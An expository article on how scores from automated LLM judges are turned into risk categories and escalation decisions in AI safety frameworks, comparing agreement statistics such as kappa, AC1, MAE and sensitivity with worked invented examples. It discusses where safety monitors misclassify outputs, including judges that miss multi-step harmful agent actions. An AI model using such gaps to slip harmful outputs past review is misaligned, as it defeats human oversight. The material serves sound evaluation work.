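# Agreement between automated risk scores and categorical thresholds in AI safety frameworks

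## Scores, categories and thresholds in AI safety work

AI companies, and the public bodies and researchers who test their systems, have to judge how dangerous an answer, an action or a whole model is. There are too many of these judgements for people to make by hand, so they leave much of the work to software that gives each case a numerical score. People then divide the range of scores into a few labelled bands and attach a consequence to each. A case in one band needs no further action, while a case in the next band up goes to a human reviewer or delays a product's release.

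A *risk score* is a number that represents how dangerous a judge considers an output, an action or a model to be. A *similarity score* represents how closely two items, such as two policy documents, match. An *automated judge* is a language model or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that assigns the score in place of a person. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators written by ten member governments of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" and "autograder" for language-model judges. RAND, an American research institute, gives the usual reason for using automated judges: expert grading is slow and expensive. It also warns that existing methods suffer from bias and drift away from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. People most want risk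 scores in those fields, so evaluators check automated judges against *reference ratings*, which people, usually experts, give to the same cases.

A *category* is one of a few ordered labels, such as low, moderate, high and critical, and a *cut-off* is the score at which one category ends and the next begins. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely language models behave as mental-health counsellors, uses a single cut-off. An automated judge scores the severity of harm in a dialogue from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more counts as harmful. With a cut-off of 3, dialogues scoring 2 would not have counted as harmful. Two experts also judged whether 100 of the dialogues were harmful, and the automated judge's verdicts matched theirs in 78 to 87 per cent of cases, though the agreement was only "fair" on a statistic that corrects for chance matches.

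An *escalation rule* sets the score or category at which a case goes to further review or gets stronger safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's safety framework, that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers mostly write capability thresholds in words, unlike cut-offs, which are numbers on a scale.

### One answer, from record to reviewer

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot for tenants. A tenant asks how to silence a gas alarm that keeps waking him. The chatbot explains how to disconnect it and adds in its last line that he should have the boiler checked. An automated judge scores the stored exchange 58 out of 100 for harmfulness. The company counts scores below 25 as low, 25 to 49 as moderate, 50 to 74 as high and 75 upwards as critical. High cases, including this one, go to a human reviewer within a day, and critical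 cases go immediately. Low and moderate cases go into an archive that nobody routinely opens.

The record, or log, comes first. It may hold the user's messages, the model's answers, any use the model made of other software, and details such as the time. Because the log is stored, a second judge can score exactly what the first one scored. But it leaves out much of what happened. If a tenant asks a model about a smell of gas, the log does not show whether the flat did smell of gas or whether the tenant followed the advice. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, excludes realised harm from its measurements for this reason. Harm also depends on where a model runs, what the user intends and what filters act on the output afterwards. A score computed from a log can therefore measure, at best, the potential for harm.

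In *FUSE*, a small language model sorts each record by type before the judge scores it. If the tenant's landlord-approved chatbot had such a sorting step, and it filed his question under home repairs, the judge might apply a rubric (a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each) that doesn't cover gas. That would be a categorization error, made before the judge assigned any score.

Scoring adds a standard that was not in the log. Its main attraction is that it makes the tenant's exchange comparable with a hundred thousand others. However, the score does not record the reasons behind it. A vague answer about something lethal and an exact answer about something merely unpleasant could both score 58, and the number does not show how well the evidence supports it. Automated grading may also have weakened the rubric. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,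 Evaluation and Science, the decision to automate grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can readily score, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted to know. For example, a judge can detect numbered instructions more easily than it can assess whether this tenant is likely to come to harm.

The cut-offs then turn 58 into "high". This adds a decision that the company made beforehand about which cases deserve the same treatment, and it discards the distance to the boundary. Scores of 51 and 74 become the same thing, while 49 and 50 part company. If the reviewer's screen shows only the label, she cannot tell a case that barely qualified from one that nearly reached critical. (Keeping the number beside the label costs almost nothing, and an organisation that throws it away has only itself to blame.)

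Escalation adds a consequence, and a human reviewer can also recover some of the information lost in earlier steps. She can read the whole exchange, look at what the tenant asked the day before, and overrule the score. If she finds that half of the high cases are harmless, the company learns that its judge is too severe, but her reviews can't reveal dangerous answers that were archived with scores of 45 and never reached her. The international guide recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A company that samples only from its review queue has not done that, however many cases it checks.

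### Documents, actions and models

The tenant's case concerned a single output, but people also score documents and whole models in much the same way. A wrong category causes different harm in each setting.

Scores for documents usually measure similarity. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) used five language models to compare the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, such as data quality or information sharing. For each heading, a model summarised both documents and gave a score from 0 to 5. Each score has its own label, such as "partial overlap" for 3 and "largely aligned" for 4, so an error of one point is also an error of one label. Three AI safety researchers rated two of the document pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points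 on average. A disagreement of that size would probably turn "largely aligned" into "partial overlap" quite often.

The reference ratings in this study also deserve some suspicion. Semitsu and his co-authors describe the three researchers' agreement as high, and their scores were fairly close, within two points of one another in 28 of the 30 comparisons. But all three chose the same label in only 8. Some labels also have a second meaning. A score of 0 means "mostly different", but the procedure also assigns 0 when one of the documents has nothing under a heading, so the score doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an omission.

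Document scores can also measure how far a text meets a standard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, against ten principles on a four-level rubric and concludes that the law achieves only partial or vague alignment with them. A wrong label in work of this kind could lead a government to believe that two sets of rules match when they don't. A company may then skip a compliance check, or officials may neglect a difference they ought to negotiate over. These harms are real, but anyone who doubts the label can still read the texts. Semitsu and colleagues recommend their method as an aid to human reviewers, which seems appropriate because its labels are typically one or two away from the experts' labels.

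People have less opportunity to review single outputs and actions. An AI agent, a model that can use other software to carry out tasks, may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone looks at the log. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades such actions on a severity scale, from harmless behaviour at level 0 to chains of escalating harmful steps at level 6. Each of three automated judges gave the exact reference level in more than 85 per cent of cases, and the average error was less than 0.4 of a level. Yet all three placed every level-6 chain at level 4. They identified the worst single step, in which the agent sent something to an outside party, but missed the later step that made matters worse.

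Whether this matters depends almost entirely on the escalation rule. An organisation that called in a human only above level 4 would miss all of the worst chains, despite the excellent overall agreement. Lowering the cut-off to include level 4 would catch them all, along with a number of harmless external actions that the judges had misread as attacks at that level. False alarms take up reviewers' time and annoy users whose legitimate work stops, while misses allow whatever harm the agent causes. With thousands of actions a day, even a small rate of either error would produce many errors.

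Models are different again because a developer may make only a handful of release decisions in a year, so it cannot rely on good luck in one to offset bad luck in another. If it places a model in too high a category, it delays a useful product and pays for unnecessary security. If the category is too low, a dangerous ability reaches every customer at once, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can withdraw them.

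It is also less clear what a single score for a model would mean. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological dangers and reported separate results for hazardous knowledge, resistance to a persistent attacker, and how usable the dangerous content was once a model gave in. They also reported how often a model did not give in, because severity means little if the model almost never complies. They chose not to add these up because the quantities have different units. Models with comparable knowledge also differed markedly in resistance. A developer that calls a model "high risk" therefore has to say which of these measures, or which combination, the label refers to.

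### Why developers' frameworks need categories

In a developer safety framework, a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such frameworks as linking assessments of capability to decisions about development and deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) cautions that implementation can be mixed. Frameworks need categories because the decisions they inform are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to release a model or add a safeguard. A staged release, in which a few customers get access before the rest, involves a choice of this kind at each stage. OpenAI's *Our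 updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly keeps two levels that "map to specific operational commitments". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

Fixing the categories in advance also helps outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitments, which would be hard if it had promised only to be more careful as its models became more dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

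None of this determines the cut-off. Microsoft, for example, sorts models into low, medium, high and critical categories using qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible while the science is young. xAI is unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. When a threshold describes helping a novice build a weapon and the evidence is a test score of 58, somebody has to decide whether 58 meets that description. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The automated score is part of the evidence they consider but does not trigger a decision by itself.

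### Good order and good decisions

Evaluators often defend an automated judge by showing that it ranks cases in roughly the same order as experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between judge and expert scores in the 13 studies that reported them, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The review advises interpreting correlation, which shows whether the judge preserves the experts' relative ordering, separately from agreement, which shows whether it assigns the same labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay marking, found that two judges could correlate equally well with human markers and still differ from each other by more than a full rubric category on every essay.

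In the chemical and biological tests, Jin and colleagues' judge broadly matched the experts' ranking but, on a 100-point scale, scored resistance to attack 23.8 points higher than the experts did and harm 18.4 points higher. The first error makes a model look safer than the experts thought it was, and the second makes it look more dangerous. On the invented company's scale, which has 25-point bands, either error would span most of a category. Averaging over more outputs tends to cancel random errors, but it would not remove these constant shifts. The team therefore uses the judge to rank models and makes no claim about their absolute risk.

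Suppose experts would have scored the chatbot's answer to the tenant at 40, where the judge gave it 58, and that the judge also scores every other case 18 points above the experts. The judge then ranks the cases exactly as the experts would, but it sends the tenant's exchange to a reviewer when the experts would have left it in the archive. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 68 would correct every such decision, but only if the shift is the same everywhere. The essay audit found signs that on some tests the shift varied with the quality of the essay. The question is therefore when a score that ranks cases well also supports the decision an organisation makes at a cut-off.

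## What each measure of agreement tests

The statistics evaluators use to compare an automated judge with reference ratings are sensitive to different errors. Some depend only on how the scores rank the cases. Others depend on the distance between the two scores for each case, or on the labels the cut-offs assign to those scores.

In an invented example, the company with the tenants' chatbot asks experts to score ten answers for harmfulness, and its automated judge scores every answer exactly 12 points higher than the experts do. The cut-offs stay at 25, 50 and 75.

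| Case | Expert score | Expert category | Judge score | Judge category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | low | 22 | low |
| 2 | 20 | low | 32 | moderate |
| 3 | 28 | moderate | 40 | moderate |
| 4 | 35 | moderate | 47 | moderate |
| 5 | 42 | moderate | 54 | high |
| 6 | 47 | moderate | 59 | high |
| 7 | 55 | high | 67 | high |
| 8 | 62 | high | 74 | high |
| 9 | 74 | high | 86 | critical |
| 10 | 88 | critical | 100 | critical |

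### Order

*Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. For n cases without ties, where d is the difference between a case's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The coefficient runs from −1, when one rater exactly reverses the other's order, to 1, when the orders are identical. In the example every d is zero, so ρ is 1.0. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that ρ can be 1 even if the intervals between the judge's scores differ from those between the reference scores. Many studies instead report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It is also 1.0 here, because adding a constant shifts the line without bending it. Of the 13 medical studies whose correlations *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collected, ten used Pearson's and three used Spearman's, so the review's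 figures don't all measure the same thing.

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, needs a yes-or-no reference, such as whether the experts put a case at 50 or above. The curve plots the share of such cases that the judge catches against its rate of false alarms, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case above the experts' line gets a higher judge score than a randomly chosen case below it, with ties counting half:

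AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½P(s₊ = s₋)

The experts put four cases above the line and six below, which makes 24 pairs with one case from each side. The judge orders all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1.0, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Neither Spearman's ρ nor the AUC changes when scores are rescaled in a way that strictly preserves their order. Suppose the judge's supplier squares each score and divides the result by 100, so that 22 becomes about 5 and 100 stays at 100. Both measures are still 1.0. But the judge's score for case 7 falls from 67 to 45, and only three cases now reach 50, compared with four for the experts and six for the original judge. An evaluator who saw only the two rank statistics could not distinguish the original judge, which sends two moderate answers to the reviewer, from the rescaled one, which leaves a high-risk answer in the archive.

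Such a change can affect all the remaining measures. Those that depend on labels would stay the same if the company converted its cut-offs along with the scores, but a cut-off is usually in a policy document that nobody edits when a supplier updates the judge.

### Distance

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between the judge's score j and the expert's score e:

MAE = Σ|j − e| / n

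The error is 12 points in the example. It would also be 12 if the judge had scored every answer 12 points too low, although case 7 would then not have reached the reviewer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of automated exam marking, warns that a judge could have a low error and still fail to separate good work from poor. For example, if all ten expert scores had been between 40 and 50, a judge that gave every answer 45 would never have been off by more than 5 points, but its scores could not have been used to rank the answers.

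The *offset* keeps the signs:

offset = Σ(j − e) / n

Here the offset is +12. Positive and negative errors cancel, so the offset can be near zero even when errors on individual cases are large. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with law graders on solutions to German exam cases. The judge's offset was −0.01 on a 100-point scale, but its mean absolute error was 10.8.

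Bland and Altman's *limits of agreement* deal with this by showing how much the differences vary around the offset:

limits = offset ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of them lie between the limits. In the ten cases the standard deviation is zero and both limits equal 12, so subtracting 12 would correct every score. Measurements rarely differ by a constant amount. *TRIAGE*, a review of metrics for medical AI, gives an example of two methods with an average difference of −27 units and limits of −95 and +41. Correcting for the average would still leave limits of about 68 units in either direction.

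According to *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, the limits also assume that the average difference and its variability stay the same along the whole scale, so Bland and Altman recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* illustrates why the plot is useful. In the original data, the two raters had a negligible systematic difference and a Spearman correlation of 0.93. In a modified version, scores were overestimated at the low end of the scale and underestimated at the high end, yet the correlation was 0.94. A harm judge with the second pattern would score the most serious cases too low. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* advises deciding beforehand, on clinical grounds, how wide the limits may be. On a scale with 25-point bands, most organisations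 would presumably want limits much narrower than one band.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = σ²(cases) / (σ²(cases) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error))

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement between single raters and is often written ICC(2,1). The example has a variance of 591 between cases, 72 between raters and no residual error, which gives 0.89. Another version measures consistency and omits the term for raters, which gives 1.0. A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the version therefore leaves unclear whether systematic differences between raters were counted. The coefficient also depends on how varied the cases are. If the expert scores had half the standard deviation, the same 12-point shift would give an ICC of 0.67, even with the same judge.

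Nagl and colleagues instead used the ICC to measure how reliable their human graders were. The ICC for the average of the graders' marks was 0.84, and it is necessarily lower for any single grader. A judge is unlikely to agree with its reference ratings much better than the people who supplied them agree with one another.

### Labels

The simplest measure of categorical agreement is the share of cases that get the same label from both raters, which papers call raw, observed or exact agreement. In the example it is 6 out of 10. *Cohen's kappa* discounts the matches that would arise if the two raters handed out their labels independently, each at their usual rates:

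κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σpₖqₖ

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₖ and qₖ are the shares of cases that the two raters put in category k. Across the four categories, the experts assigned 2, 4, 3 and 1 cases, and the judge assigned 1, 3, 4 and 2. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.44, which is "moderate" on a widely used verbal scale.

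Ordinary kappa treats a confusion of low with critical as no worse than a confusion of low with moderate. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, provided for partial credit. The quadratic version counts each disagreement by the square of the number of categories it spans:

κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)²oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²eᵢⱼ

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the expert puts in category i and the judge in category j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected there by chance. All four disagreements in the example span one category. The numerator is 0.4 and the denominator is 1.78, so *quadratic weighted kappa* is 0.78. Linear weights would give 0.62. The same ten pairs of labels can therefore give a kappa of 0.44, 0.62 or 0.78, depending on the weights. The 0.78 is appropriate for someone who considers near misses almost harmless, but it is misleading when the neighbouring label triggers a different action,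 because a miss by one category then has the full consequence.

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* describe a single cut-off:

sensitivity = cases correctly flagged / all cases that the reference flags

specificity = cases correctly cleared / all cases that the reference clears

At the company's threshold of 50, the judge flags all four cases that the experts would flag, so its sensitivity is 1.0. It clears only four of the six that they would clear, so its specificity is 0.67. The reviewer therefore receives six cases instead of four, a 50% increase in her workload, even though the rank correlation is perfect. The example contains no random error, which would move more cases across the threshold.

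The same divergence appears in real comparisons. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. The researchers then compared each model's kappa with the kappas among the human annotators, and nine of the 36 did not pass this second test.

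### The dispute over kappa

When one category dominates, kappa can be very low even though the raters agree on nearly everything, as Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, explains that as one category approaches the whole of the data, chance agreement approaches observed agreement, and small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots the effect for two equally accurate raters and finds that it becomes evident once a category makes up more than 60 per cent of cases. Safety data can be far more lopsided than that, because most of what a chatbot writes is harmless.

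*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the extreme case. In one of its datasets, RewardBench, the judge must pick the better answer in each of 2,981 pairs. The standard loading procedure always puts the better answer in position A, so every reference label is "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. When the researchers shuffled the positions, kappa for the 21 judges was between 0.62 and 0.90.

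*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and relies instead on raw agreement and two substitutes. One is prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is raw agreement, so it only puts raw agreement on a different scale. The other is AC1, from Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). For two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the raters call positive. This estimate shrinks as the labels become more skewed, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

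Others, by contrast, prefer kappa because they consider it robust to imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studies answers to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa for this reason. Its three LLM judges had kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against the human consensus.

Each side is partly right, as the invented figures below illustrate. In each row, a judge sorts 1,000 outputs into harmful and harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

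| Situation | Harmful outputs | Caught | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Harm is rare, same judge | 10 | 9 | 99 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Harm is rare, judge flags nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The first two rows support the critics. In both, the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful outputs and passes 90 per cent of harmless ones, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14 because the base rate is lower in the second row. Kappas from datasets with different base rates are therefore a poor way to compare judges.

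In the third row, however, kappa is the better guide, because a judge that missed every harmful output gets an AC1 of 0.99. Published examples of the paradox often have this form. In one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement, but the raters agree only on cases in one category. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people report on social media, attributes its kappas of 0.000 to the paradox and offers its high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. But these zeros arose where one annotator had used the more common label every time, which gives no evidence that the annotator could spot an exception. A kappa of zero is therefore a fair warning if the purpose is to find rare dangerous cases.

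*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. It recommends choosing a judge by balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the base rate and gives a judge that flags nothing only 0.50. This is sensible when the true labels are known, but in safety work those labels are often the opinions of experts who disagree with one another. Balanced accuracy also fails to reflect a difference that a review team would quickly notice. It is 0.90 in both of the first two rows, but in the second, 99 of the judge's 108 flags are false.

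The best response to the paradox is to still report kappa, but alongside raw agreement and the rates for each category. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports kappa, AC1 and raw agreement together, which is better than choosing the most flattering of them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking kappa for each category, because a paradox can arise from a single category and go unnoticed in the overall value. In the psychosis study, kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, a spread that an average would conceal. When there are only a few categories, the full cross-table of expert and judge labels fits in a few lines, and readers can compute any of these statistics from it.

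### The gap in the study of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues make the broadest recent case for correcting for chance. They ran 21 language models as judges on three datasets, including MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Human raters had marked either the first or second answer as better, or the two as tied. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, but its exact agreement with the human labels was 0.849. The gap between exact agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three balanced labels, and conclude that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

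The arithmetic does not support this explanation. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that any pair of figures implies:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

Chance agreement can reach 0.69 only if the judge gives at least 69 per cent of cases the same label, which is hard to reconcile with a balanced set. If chance agreement were 0.33, exact agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

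The likely cause is that the two numbers describe different sets of cases. The paper's exact-agreement figure leaves out cases that the human raters marked as ties. Kappa very probably includes them, because Norman and colleagues describe only the exact-agreement figure as "tie-excluded" and list the labels for MT-Bench as A, B and tie. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.67 over all the cases.

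Two checks support this reading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the original MT-Bench study, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time with ties included and 85 per cent without them. The puzzle almost disappears on RewardBench, which has no ties to remove. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.943 there on exact agreement and 0.879 on kappa, which implies chance agreement of 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected when two labels are shuffled.

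So roughly half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from leaving out the ties, and the rest comes from chance agreement. The researchers' advice to report a chance-corrected figure still holds, because a fall from 0.67 to 0.51 is large enough to matter. But their gap can't be used to convert an agreement rate from another dataset into a kappa. They are also wrong that balanced labels raise chance agreement. When both raters use each label at the same rate, chance agreement for a given number of labels is lowest if all the labels are equally common.

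### Choosing a measure for a use

Nagl and colleagues make a good argument for reporting several measures. In their German exam study, three graders independently marked each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The judge's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the graders' average, which matters for ranking the systems that wrote the solutions. A judge with a constant bias could have the same correlation, so the researchers also reported the mean absolute error, which was 10.8 points. For the pass/fail decision at 50 points, they computed a kappa of 0.60, noting that "high continuous correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold". They also compared these results with the disagreement among the graders. The judge's errors look less alarming given that the graders' highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

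Reporting many measures lets an evaluator pick a favourite after seeing the results. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human raters on 70 summaries of survey comments. Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.3 had the highest raw agreement, at 79 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 76 per cent raw agreement but the highest kappa, 0.44, because its labels would have matched the human ones less often by chance. Llama 3.3 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.63. These differences are small enough to be noise, but an evaluator could have used one of these measures to justify recommending any of the three models.

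An organisation can keep the results from influencing its choice of measure by choosing before it sees them, based on how it will use the score. None of the measures in the table below shows whether a score of 58 corresponds to a particular probability of harm, which is a matter of calibration.

| Use of the score | Measure | Value in the ten-case example | Survives an order-preserving change of scale? | What it can miss |
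|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Spearman's ρ | 1.0 | Yes | A constant shift or a stretched scale |
| Ranking | AUC | 1.0 | Yes | A badly placed cut-off |
| Measuring | Mean absolute error | 12 | No | The direction of the errors |
| Measuring | Offset with limits of agreement | +12, limits 12 and 12 | No | A trend along the scale, unless someone plots the differences |
| Measuring | Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.89 | No | A large shift, if the cases vary widely |
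| Sorting | Cohen's kappa, with raw agreement and rates per category | 0.44, with 60% raw agreement | No | The size of each disagreement |
| Sorting, where near misses cost little | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | No | Frequent errors of one category |
| Escalating | Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off | 1.0 and 0.67 at 50 | No, unless the cut-off moves too | The number of false alarms when harm is rare |

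## How binning turns small score differences into different categories

In the ten-case example, the judge was wrong by the same 12 points every time, so moving each cut-off by 12 points would correct every label. Real judges also make random errors, which moving the cut-offs cannot correct. The number of labels that change depends on the size of these errors and how many cases lie near a cut-off. A correlation coefficient reflects the size of these errors but not where the cut-offs are.

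### The misplacement formula

Treat the expert score as correct, and suppose that the judge's score equals the expert score plus a random error. The error averages zero and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. When the expert score lies d points from a cut-off, the judge puts the case on the wrong side only if the error points towards the cut-off and exceeds d. The probability of this is

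P(wrong side) = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. With s = 8, an answer that deserves 58 has a 16 per cent chance of scoring below the company's cut-off of 50. For an answer that deserves 52 the chance is 40 per cent, and for one that deserves 66 it is 2 per cent.

To get the share of all cases on the wrong side, sum this probability over the cases. If a fraction f of them lies in each one-point stretch of the scale around the cut-off, the sum is

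share misplaced = 2fs × ∫₀^∞ Φ(−z) dz = 2fs / √(2π) ≈ 0.8 × s × f

The factor of 2 counts both sides of the cut-off. If the expert scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, then f = 0.01. With s = 8, about 6.4 per cent of cases end up on the wrong side of any one cut-off, and about 19 per cent change category across the company's three cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75. The judge's correlation with the experts is still √(833/897), or 0.96, because the expert scores have a variance of 833 and the errors add only 64.

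For normal errors, 0.8 × s is also the mean absolute error. For errors of any shape, the misplaced share is the mean absolute error multiplied by f, provided that cases lie evenly around the cut-off. An evaluator can therefore roughly estimate the misplaced share from a published mean absolute error. The judge in the German exam study had a mean absolute error of 10.8 points, so it would put about 11 per cent of solutions on the wrong side of the pass mark if the marks lay evenly over the 100-point scale.

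Examiners have long made the same calculation. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, takes the area of the normal curve beyond the pass mark for each level of ability and sums it over all candidates. His simulated exam has a reliability of 0.92, so 92 per cent of the variance in scores comes from real differences between candidates, but it still misclassifies 11.5 per cent of them, close to the 12 per cent that the short formula gives. Precision matters for a pass/fail decision mainly near the pass mark, and when Rudner added ten questions that discriminated best there, the figure fell to about 8 per cent.

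A reviewer has the opposite problem, because she knows the judge's score and wants to know what the experts would have said. JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement standards, covers this direction in its guidance on deciding whether a product meets a specification. If the inspector knew little about the item beforehand, the same formula applies with the measured value in place of the true one. For a range with two ends, the probability that the true value lies inside is the difference between two values of Φ. If the judge scores an answer at 58, the probability that the experts would put it between 50 and 75 is

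Φ(17/8) − Φ(−8/8) = 0.98 − 0.16 = 0.82

The label "high" is therefore wrong about one time in five or six, and an answer that scores exactly 50 is as likely to be moderate as high. In one of JCGM's examples, a motor oil's measured viscosity is within the permitted range, but the oil has only a 66 per cent chance of meeting the specification because the measurement's standard uncertainty is nearly half the width of the range.

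### The number of bands

Each extra cut-off adds another point where a random error can change a label. The table shows the share of cases in the wrong category when expert scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and all bands have equal width.

| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation with experts | 2 bands | 4 bands | 5 bands | 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.99 | 3% | 10% | 13% | 29% |
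| 8 points | 0.96 | 6% | 19% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 points | 0.92 | 10% | 28% | 36% | 62% |

The correlation is the same across each row. A paper that reports a correlation of 0.96 and exact agreement of 50 per cent may have a good judge and a ten-band scale. Exact agreement is a poor way to compare schemes with different numbers of bands, because it counts every move between bands equally. In the ten-band scheme, only about 6 per cent of cases move by more than one band, and a one-band move is a smaller error than a move between two halves of the scale, so the lower agreement does not mean that the scheme is worse.

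So far only the judge has made errors, but experts make them too. Suppose two raters' scores both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of r between them, and each rater's scores are split at the median. The two labels match with probability

agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the raters assign the same category 85.6 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so kappa is 0.71. To reach 95 per cent agreement, they would need a correlation of 0.988, which few pairs of human experts achieve on tasks that require judgement.

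In educational measurement, classification *accuracy* is the agreement between a candidate's label and the one their true score would earn, and classification *consistency* is the agreement between their labels from two equivalent tests. Candidates rarely sit a test twice, so Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, developed a way to estimate both from a single sitting. Their method uses the test's reliability to calculate an equivalent number of separate questions, then estimates the distribution of true scores. Young and Yoon (1998), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications in a Standards-Referenced Assessment*, applied the method to a school assessment that reports results in ordered categories.

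Consistency is usually lower than accuracy because both of the labels being compared can be wrong. In the company's four-band scheme with s = 8, the judge's labels would be wrong for 19 per cent of answers, but two independent runs of the judge would disagree on 27 per cent. Similarly, if an evaluator compares the judge with a single expert who is as erratic as the judge, a disagreement rate of 27 per cent overstates how often the judge is wrong.

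### Scores that bunch together

A judge that avoids the ends of the scale changes labels even when its scores contain no random error. Suppose it gives every answer 10 points plus 0.8 times the expert score. It ranks the answers exactly as the experts do, the correlation is 1.0 and a score of 50 stays at 50. But an answer needs an expert score of 81.25 to reach the critical band, so a quarter of the critical answers drop to high, and a quarter of the low ones rise to moderate. If the judge instead gave 25 points plus half the expert score, only an answer with an expert score of 100 would count as critical.

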